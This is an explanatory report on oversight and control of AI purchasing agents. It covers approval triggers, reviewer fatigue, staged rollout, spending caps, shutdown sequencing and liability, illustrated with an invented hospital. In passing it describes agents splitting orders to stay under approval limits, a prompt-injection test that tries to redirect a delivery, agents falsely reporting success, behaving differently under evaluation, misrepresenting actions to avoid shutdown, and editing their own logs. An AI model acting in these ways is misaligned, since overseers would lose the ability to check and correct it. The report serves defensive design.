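A limit based on amount is also easy to get around by splitting an order. Suppose the group holds every order above $10,000 for approval, and an agent needs 480 cases of saline, which cost $24,000. The order tool returns a message that the order needs approval. The agent's instructions still require delivery by Wednesday, and three orders of 160 cases, at $8,000 each, would meet that deadline without approval. The agent could split the order without being told to avoid review, and a human buyer with the same deadline might do the same. Three wards ordering separately for themselves would produce the same pattern without trying to avoid review.

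As with the ten sub-agents, the remedy is to keep a running total, in this case for each product and delivery address over several days. With a limit of $10,000, the second order would wait for review because it brings the total to $16,000. The program that keeps this total has to run outside the agent and count every agent's orders. It should also compare the total with normal use at that address, because otherwise a warehouse that takes $50,000 of saline every week would trigger a review with every delivery.

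### What people do with requests for approval

The most detailed public figures on human review of agents' actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which draws on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

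Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the same study, gives a rate of 5% of turns for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and hands back to the user.)

People may move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they learn where it goes wrong. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust", though it adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit a preference they already had. The interruptions may have another explanation, since someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked and so has less need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

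Neither figure measures how many mistakes users caught, or whether they caught them in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. In coding, interrupting late often does little harm because the programmer can restore the earlier version of a file. A buyer cannot undo an order this way if the agent places it in its final step.

In a discussion of Anthropic's Auto Mode for Claude Code, Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate for individual permission requests at 93%. This rate alone does not show whether people review carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sound. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and each rejects 70. A careful reviewer might reject all 50 harmful requests, while one who rejects at random would stop about three or four. Since both approve 93%, an organisation has to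 know how many of the harmful requests people approved to judge the quality of review.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, is a reason to expect that number to be uncomfortably high. It may also partly explain the doctors' high rate of agreement in Utah's prescription trial. The hospital could reduce the problem by having its buyer read the ward's note and type the quantity herself before the agent's figure appears, so that she can compare the two. This takes longer, so it suits the few orders where a mistake would be serious.

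It can also measure the problem. Each month, staff could put 20 orders with deliberate mistakes into the approval queue, with a block that stops them from reaching the supplier, and count how many the buyer rejects. If she rejects 14, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with only 20 orders the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Repeating the test for several months would narrow that range. Some of the deliberate mistakes should look ordinary, such as 12 bags where the ward asked for 12 cases, because anybody would notice an order for a million.

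### People who only watch

Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty with monitoring in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Marro and Torr summarise it, people who switch from operating a system to watching it become less able to intervene when it fails unexpectedly. They lose the practice that kept up their skills. The automation handles the routine cases and leaves them the unusual ones, which require the most skill and which they have practised least.

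At the invented hospital, a buyer who places 45 orders a day knows that one ward always forgets to mention the bag size. After two years of watching an agent place the orders, she may have forgotten this, and her replacement will never have known it, but the hospital's chart would still list both of them as "human oversight".

Marro and Torr think agents worsen the problem because they often work on important data without clear logs or a clear way to refer issues to a person. The hospital can add both with software, but its buyers need to spend time keeping up their skill, for example by placing all the orders by hand one day a month. That day also shows whether the hospital could manage with the agent switched off.

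### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI in finance on 15 October 2026. The June draft gave transactions above a set amount as its example of what a person should approve. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft also suggested dual authorisation, in which two people must agree, and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems.

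The final version puts more weight on oversight of agents. According to a Reuters report on CNA, the board now says that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, how autonomous and complex the system is, and how well people can explain its output. Under those criteria, a small payment could need more scrutiny than a large one, for instance if it goes to a stranger and nobody can explain the agent's output.

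The board also removed a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea had some merit, because agents need something similar to the identity, limited access and manager that a firm gives each employee. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls for agents and staff overlap, but it wanted firms to focus on the capabilities they need, such as tracing who invoked or approved an agent, rather than on the analogy.

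The analogy is most misleading about trust. A manager checks a new buyer closely for some months and then less, because a person who has ordered sensibly for a year will probably continue to, and will ask if an order looks absurd. But the final guidance says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It also warns that their actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. A year of good orders is therefore weaker evidence if the vendor replaced the model last week. A hospital that relaxed its approvals because of that record should tighten them again after such a change.

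DIGIT's voluntary guidance, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), describes its 12 practices as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks. Human oversight is the tenth practice. A bank still has to decide what should trigger a human review, and so does a hospital, which the guidance does not cover.

### When each side expects the other to check

When both sides of a transaction use agents, it may go unchecked because each organisation expects the other to check it. The hospital's managers may expect the supplier's order clerk to ring about anything strange, as she always has, and the supplier's managers may assume that no hospital would let an agent spend $60,000 without asking someone. Each assumption was reasonable when the other side employed a person for the job.

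If a reviewer on each side independently catches 70% of errors, only 9% get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If each reviewer relaxes because the other exists and catches only 20%, then 64% get through (0.8 × 0.8), more than twice the 30% that one careful reviewer working alone would miss.

Several responses to the board's June draft raised this kind of problem. Ramasamy, who responded as an individual, argues that the risk lies more in the hand-off between agents, where information is lost and accountability is divided, than in any single model. Foveal Risk Advisory objects that the draft's practice on human oversight covers how an institution monitors its own agents but not what happens to the payment rights of a customer on the other side. It also credits the draft with acknowledging that people cannot continuously monitor agents in practice.

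Speed makes that limit worse. Two agents that exchange ten messages at six seconds each finish in a minute, but a reviewer may need three minutes to understand the order. Watching the conversation is then of little use unless the order is held before it becomes final. The hospital and the supplier could agree that any order outside the usual pattern remains provisional for two hours, during which either side can cancel it for free. That would give both reviewers time to act, but it would slow delivery when the order was right.

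They should also agree in the contract which side's staff check what. The hospital is better placed to check the quantity against the ward's need, and the supplier to check that the item and unit match its catalogue. Each order could include a field with the name of the person who approved it and the time, or "none" if nobody did. Neither side could then honestly assume that someone had checked an order when nobody had, although a name in the field would not show that the person read the order carefully.

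### Approving everything that matters, or watching and interrupting

The case for prior approval is that it is the only form of review that can reliably prevent irreversible harm, and that it identifies a person who agreed to the action. The American College of Physicians takes this position on Utah's prescription renewals.

Opponents reply that people asked to approve everything stop reading the requests. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a vendor's article about Anthropic's study, argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that what matters is that they can intervene when needed. The rise in auto-approval gives this some support, since a safeguard gives no protection once experienced users switch it off.

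That argument has its own weaknesses. Like any vendor that sells agents, Anthropic gains when customers let them run for longer. The evidence comes from programmers, who can usually undo a mistake and who understand the agent's work about as well as anyone could. The evidence also doesn't show that their interruptions prevent as much harm as approvals would have.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what people would have to approve. The hypothetical hospital's agent makes 125 tool calls for each saline order, and 124 of them only read data. At three minutes per approval, reviewing every call would require about 35 full-time staff, while reviewing only the orders would take one person 50 hours a month. Reviewer fatigue is therefore a very strong objection to reviewing every call but a fairly weak one to reviewing only the orders.

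Monitoring agents costs less than having a person review each action beforehand, and may work as well when the harm would come hours later and someone could still cancel the action. A person must decide before the agent acts if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. A hospital that cannot afford enough reviewers for its agents' irreversible actions should have the agents take fewer of them.

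### Triggers for approval

A trigger should depend on facts that ordinary software can check. An agent's reported uncertainty can be an additional reason for a review, but its reported confidence should never cancel one, since that confidence may be high even when the model has confused bags with cases. Shankar, in another response to the board's draft, warns about triggers that rely on a model's assessment of itself, and points out that the weakness could extend across many institutions. If they all use the same model, the same mistake could go unreviewed at every one of them.

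Four triggers cover most of the failures in the invented saline orders:

| Trigger | Example of a rule (invented) | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A payment that nobody can recall, a deletion without a backup, or goods that the hospital could neither return nor use | Whether the action is necessary, and whether a reversible one would do |
| New counterparty | The first three orders with a supplier, or the first payment to any bank account | The supplier's identity, through a telephone number from an independent source |
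| Changed terms | New bank details, a different unit, a price more than 10% higher, or a new cancellation rule | The old terms beside the new ones, and who asked for the change |
| Unusual total | A week's orders for one product and address at more than double, or less than half, the normal amount | The ward's original note, and a count of the stock if the note is unclear |

The last rule covers amounts that are unusually low as well as unusually high, because a shortage can do more harm than a surplus. When the ward needed 12 cases and received 12 bags, the order was worth only $50, so no upper limit would have stopped it. The "Changed terms" rule would also have caught it, because the purchasing agent wrote "units" where its orders normally specify cases.

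None of the four rules would catch CommBank's flight to Brisbane, which the agent could have bought from a familiar airline on its usual terms and at a normal price. To find mistakes like that, the hospital group could have someone spend an hour a day reading a random 20 of the actions that triggered no rule. If about 18 of the remaining 2,280 are wrong, a month's sample of 400 would contain around three errors. Catching those three would do little to protect the group directly, but they would be enough to show what kind of mistake the rules are missing.

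A request for approval needs a deadline and a default outcome. If nobody answers a request to order hospital supplies within, say, four hours, the order should lapse and the ward should get a message, so that an unanswered request is never treated as approved. For urgent supplies, the request should go to a second person well before the deadline, because letting the order lapse protects the hospital's money but could leave a patient without saline.

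Before switching the triggers on, the group can run them over the last three months of orders and count how many each would have held. If the total is 120 a day, one reviewer can cope. If it is 600, she would have 30 hours of reading a day, and it is better to narrow the triggers or hire more reviewers than to have her rush through approvals.

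## Testing, limiting, stopping and undoing

Human review cannot be the only protection, because a buyer who catches 70% of an agent's mistakes still misses 30%. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) divide technical controls into those that make a failure less likely and those that limit its damage. They expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adds several of each.

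### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent waits ten minutes for a supplier to confirm an order, then orders from a second supplier. In testing, the simulated supplier always replied within a minute. The real supplier's sales agent takes 15 minutes on busy mornings, and its owner tested it only with customers who waited for its reply. Both agents passed every test, but on the first busy morning the hospital receives the same order from both suppliers.

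Reid and colleagues argue that such failures cannot be broken down into faults of individual agents, so an organisation has to test the whole system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends testing agents both individually and together. In its example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents do their jobs, but a customer can be promised a refund that is then blocked.

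The hospital can build a simulated supplier, carrier and bank for its tests. A program with scripted replies makes a test easy to repeat but covers only situations that somebody thought of. A language model in the supplier's role gives more varied replies. The supplier's real agent, connected to a test account so that no goods are shipped, is the most realistic option but requires the supplier's cooperation.

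| Condition (invented) | What the simulated side does | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The confirmation arrives after the agent's deadline | Only one order exists at the end |
| Contradictory replies | The sales agent writes "confirmed", but the order list shows "cancelled" | It orders nothing more and asks a buyer |
| Partial delivery | The carrier brings 60 of 100 cases and records "delivered" | The hospital does not pay for the missing 40 |
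| Hostile text | A product description includes an instruction to change the delivery address | The address stays the same |
| Copies of one model | Twenty hospitals' agents read the same notice of low stock | Total orders stay close to what the wards use |

Testers should judge each run by the supplier's order list, the stock and the bank account, because an agent may report success when it has failed. For the last test, they can repeat the run with a mix of models. If orders then rise less, the shared model is probably part of the problem. The supplier is better placed than any one hospital to run this test, because it knows how all its customers normally order.

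In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Five Eyes agencies also recommend chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

Two of IMDA's case studies describe tests that a deployer could adapt. In one, Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer screen. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and in many cases included personal details that the application did not need. The testers logged the agent's reasoning at every step and found that it sometimes treated such details as relevant, or assumed that it had to include everything it had been given. A developer could use this finding to write more specific instructions. Another agent, which had to talk to chatbots, sometimes opened web addresses that a malicious chatbot gave it.

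In the other case study, testers checked whether an internal system at the property company City Developments Limited leaked data. They used seven accounts with different access rights and asked about four areas of the business. They approached a forbidden topic indirectly over several messages from a restricted account, then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. A hospital could similarly test whether a supplier's sales agent reveals another hospital's prices.

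### How much a clean test proves

If an agent completes *n* test orders without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

```
chance of no failure in n trials = (1 - p)^n

(1 - p)^n = 0.05  gives  p ≈ 3 / n
```

Here *p* is the failure rate. With 300 clean trials, the hospital can say that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. To support a claim of under 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials in total if one fails. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one bad order a month at this hospital.

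The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and trials with one model are not fully so. If a ward's note confuses the model once, it will probably do so again, while a clear note may pass a hundred times and add little information. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

```
effective trials = n / (1 + (m - 1) × c)

m = runs of each note
c = how similar the results of those runs are, from 0 to 1
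```

Suppose the hospital runs 30 notes 100 times each and *c* is 0.2. Its 3,000 trials then provide about as much information as 144 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2 in 100. Running 3,000 different notes once each would be much more informative. Repeats still help show whether the agent treats the same note consistently. IMDA recommends both repeated tests and varied data.

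Trials that use different notes are still not fully independent, because the same model reads every note. If that model misreads the word "carton" and no test note contains the word, 3,000 clean trials will not reveal the problem. The count of clean trials also starts again when the vendor replaces the model.

The rule is no help against attackers, who search for a message that works and then reuse it, rather than picking messages at random. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

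### From read-only to full use

Some failures appear only in real work, so a deployer should extend an agent's powers gradually. A possible plan for the invented hospital has four steps:

| Step | What the agent may do | When the hospital moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Draft orders while a buyer places the real ones | After 1,000 drafts, if staff can explain every difference from the buyer's orders and none would have caused serious harm |
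| Small sums | Place orders up to $500 with one supplier, which a buyer checks the same day | After 1,000 orders with the right item, unit and address, and a drill in which staff stop the agent within five minutes |
| Ordinary orders | Place orders up to $5,000 with the usual suppliers, with approval triggers and an hourly cap | After 3,000 orders without a serious error, if payments match deliveries |
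| Full use | Order from every supplier under contract, with the same triggers and suitable caps | It goes back a step after a serious error or a change of model |

At 1,000 orders a month, this takes at least five months, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. The hospital could ask for a fixed version of the model in its contract. It could also save the ward notes from the first step and run them through each new version, which would take hours instead of a month.

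GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has used a similar approach for coding agents, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. In October 2025, GovTech gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without access to MCP servers. It then prepared central logging and a list of approved servers before starting to offer the agents to other agencies' developers.

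A small trial cannot reveal every problem that full use will cause. While only one hospital uses an agent, the supplier's clerks can still answer every call. Queues and feedback loops may develop only when many customers use agents, so the hospital should keep watching for them after the last step of the rollout.

### Limiting the damage

The amount at risk from a repeating error depends on three things:

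```
exposure = rate × value × time to detection

50 orders a minute × $5,000 × 10 minutes = $2.5 million
```

An hourly cap of $100,000 would stop the same faulty loop after 20 orders, or 24 seconds. The cap would rarely interfere with ordinary work, because the invented hospital spends about $28,000 in a normal working hour. But if the agent may resume when the next hour begins, the loop could spend $800,000 in an eight-hour day. Reaching the cap should stop the agent and alert a person, who can lift the cap if the orders are genuine.

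The cap, like any hard limit on an agent, has to be enforced outside the model. IMDA likewise prefers blocking an action with access controls to instructing the agent in a prompt not to take it.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, had no effective cap of this kind on 1 August 2012, when its automated order router, which did not use a language model, began sending millions of orders to the market. According to the SEC, the router was processing 212 small customer orders at the time. It made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost over $460 million.

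Knight's router normally split each customer's order into smaller ones. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers. The old code on that server had once included a counter that stopped the small orders when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares.

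Several checks could have prevented the loss or reduced it:

- A second technician could have confirmed that every server had the new code.
- Knight could have retested the old code after moving the counter, or deleted it.
- Staff could have acted on 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error before the market opened. The SEC notes that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts.
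- A control just before orders left the firm could have blocked them. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted positions, but no software enforced it.

Detection can take far longer than 45 minutes. In a case involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, the access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, at least 44 days later. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, at least ten days after OpenAI knew and 84 days after the access. A deployer therefore needs to limit both the time it takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to tell the organisation affected.

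Slow errors can also stay below a spending cap. One unnecessary $5,000 order a day would cost the hospital $420,000 over 84 days without reaching a cap of $100,000 an hour, so someone still has to compare what the hospital orders with what it uses.

### What a stop leaves behind

Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. Halting the invented hospital's purchasing agent stops its next order, but other things carry on:

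- An order that it sent just before the stop may still go through.
- The supplier's sales agent keeps preparing confirmed orders, and the carrier's agent keeps booking trucks for them.
- Reserved delivery slots stay blocked until they expire.
- Sub-agents with their own credentials may keep ordering.
- If the agent was changing suppliers, it may have cancelled the old delivery without placing the new one.

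The sequence of the shutdown therefore matters. If the hospital first cancels every credential, it may lose the means to cancel orders. A safer procedure would be:

1. Block all new orders and payments at the software that passes on the agent's tool calls, including those from sub-agents.
2. Keep recording incoming messages, so that late confirmations do not disappear.
3. Tell the supplier and carrier which orders to hold, through a channel that a person reads.
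4. Compare the hospital's open orders with the supplier's list, and have a buyer complete, cancel or hold each one. She needs a separate login that still works.
5. Cancel the agent's remaining credentials, and restart it only after someone has found and corrected the fault.

Staff should check the supplier's order list and the hospital's network records to confirm that the agent has stopped. The agent's reply is not enough, because the Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

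A hurried repair can also make things worse. While Knight's router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old code then began running on those servers too.

### When halting is itself dangerous

In some systems, an agent that stops can do more harm than one that makes mistakes. Before deployment, the organisation needs to define a safe state, a condition in which the system can continue without the agent for a known length of time.

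Suppose the invented hospital has 40 cases of saline left when it stops the agent. The wards use 100 cases a week, so the stock will last 2.8 days. If delivery takes two days, somebody has to place the next order within about 19 hours. A suitable safe state would be the old stock program with a fixed order size, plus a buyer on call for anything unusual. If the buyers place orders by hand one day a month to keep up their skills, the hospital can test the old program on the same day.

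On a power grid, there may be only seconds to act. Suppose an agent is moving load from one line to another so that a crew can make repairs. If it halts after disconnecting the first line, the second may overload. Freezing the grid in that state is unsafe, and so is undoing the last step if the crew has already started work. The ordinary control system should take over and keep both lines within their limits while an operator decides what to do. An even better design would have the agent propose the whole sequence and conventional software carry it out, so that the agent could stop at any point without leaving the switch half finished.

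The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend graceful degradation, where a system keeps some functions when others fail. The operator of a hospital or grid has to decide in advance which functions must continue.

### Reversal, compensation and the irreversible

A deployer can reverse some actions completely, but for others it can only take a new action that makes up for part of the harm.

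| Type of action | Invented example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The hospital cancels an order before the supplier starts packing | Almost nothing |
| Open to compensation | The supplier takes back 1,100 unwanted cases for a fee | The fee, the transport cost and the lost time |
| Irreversible | An agent sends patient records to a stranger | The stranger may keep copies |

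One action can move through all three rows. The hospital can cancel a saline order for free in the first two hours. Once the truck has arrived, returning the 1,100 cases costs $10,250, which is a 15% fee on the price of $50 per case plus $2,000 for transport. The supplier will not take the saline back after it expires. Fast detection therefore makes more actions reversible.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend restoring an earlier version of an agent when its behaviour becomes unpredictable, but this does not undo what the agent did. A hospital, for example, would still have to correct each wrong order and any stock record it changed, and find out who acted on the wrong figures in the meantime.

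Dayos, a software company with headquarters in Singapore, uses reversibility to decide what its own IT support agent may do alone. According to IMDA's case study, the agent handles the 60% of support tickets that are low-risk and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. (Dayos sells the platform on which it built the agent, and the case study gives no error rates.)

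Even a small action by an AI agent can harm someone outside the transaction in a way the agent cannot undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved classes in an Australian gym's booking system further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A spending cap would not have prevented this, because the other customer lost a place on the list rather than money. The booking system should not have let one customer's login change another customer's entry.

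### Records that two organisations can compare

To reconstruct a failed order, investigators need matching records from the hospital and the supplier:

- the order number and idempotency key, so that both sides can find the same request
- the exact message that one side sent and the other received
- the data each agent had read beforehand, such as the stock count and its version number
- the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time
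- the approval or signed mandate, if there was one
- the final result, including any retry or cancellation
- the time of each event, from clocks that both organisations keep accurate

Small differences between clocks can decide a dispute. Suppose the hospital logs a cancellation as sent at 14:00, and the supplier logs the truck as leaving at 14:01. If the supplier's clock is two minutes fast, the truck really left at 13:59, before the cancellation.

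An agent that could edit its own logs might erase evidence of what it had done. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and IMDA recommends preventing anyone from deleting records of failures. An organisation can also lose evidence by not keeping its logs long enough. If an error came to light after 84 days, as in the Medicare portal case, a supplier that kept its logs for only 60 days would have no record of how the error began.

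### Who pays for a mistake

Current law mostly leaves the loss with whoever the agent acts for, unless a contract moves it to someone else. For payments, much depends on whether the customer authorised them. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a bank may well treat a purchase as authorised if the customer gave the agent the card. Businesses usually have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers most business bank transfers in the United States, a bank that correctly follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with its customer can generally treat the payment as the customer's own.

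Contract law does not usually excuse the hospital either. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every US state, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An order for 1,200 cases would therefore probably bind the hospital. It could argue that the order was a mistake, and its case would be stronger if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the quantity was wrong.

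*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how difficult this argument can be when both sides use programs. After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the court looked at what the person who wrote its program knew. That program followed fixed rules. It is unclear how a court would apply this approach to a language model, since no programmer chose the terms that the model accepts.

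The hospital might recover some of its loss from the agent's vendor, but the vendor's terms may exclude this. IMDA advises organisations to settle security duties and performance guarantees in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps.

### The Five Eyes and Singapore guidance compared

The Australian Signals Directorate published the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May 2026. Singapore launched its framework in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May and June. Both contain non-binding recommendations for organisations.

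| | Five Eyes agencies | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones | Those whose benefits justify the remaining risk |
| Testing | Attacks, broken components and different levels of autonomy | Agents alone and together, in realistic conditions |
| Rollout | More access and autonomy in stages | Gradual, by user, tool or system |
| Limits | Minimum permissions, rate limits and short-lived credentials | Minimum tools and data, preferably enforced by software |
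| Stopping | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Pause for review, or shut down and use a fallback in severe cases |
| Undoing | Restore earlier versions, and require approval where errors are costly | Assess reversibility first, and require approval for irreversible actions |

The Five Eyes advice and IMDA's framework differ most on whether to deploy at all. The hypothetical hospital's agent commits $5 million a month and orders supplies that patients need, so it would hardly count as low-risk. A hospital that followed the Five Eyes advice would let the agent only draft orders, while under IMDA's framework it could let the agent place them with suitable limits and approvals.

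The Five Eyes position follows from the agencies' doubts about testing, and it is the safer choice for an agent that reads untrusted web pages. It may be too strict for an agent that can only place capped orders with a few known suppliers. IMDA's framework is more useful to an organisation that has already decided to deploy, but many of its case studies describe organisations' own products or practices and include little about failures.

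The hospital cannot use either document to make its supplier join a test, stop an agent, keep logs or report a failure. IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder across organisational boundaries, especially without inside access to the other system. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents prove who they are and that their code is unmodified, but an unmodified agent can still confuse bags with cases.

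The hospital can ask for these things in its supply contract. For example, the two organisations could agree to:

- test their agents together twice a year, and again after either side changes its model
- act on a request to hold an order within five minutes, at any hour
- report a suspected failure within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown
- keep matching records for at least a year and share them after an incident
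- decide in advance who pays for a mistaken order, a late cancellation and a return

A large supplier may refuse some of these terms, and a distributor the agent has just found online will probably not have agreed to any of them. The hospital could still let the agent make a small purchase from such a distributor if the hospital can afford to lose the money and no patient depends on the delivery.
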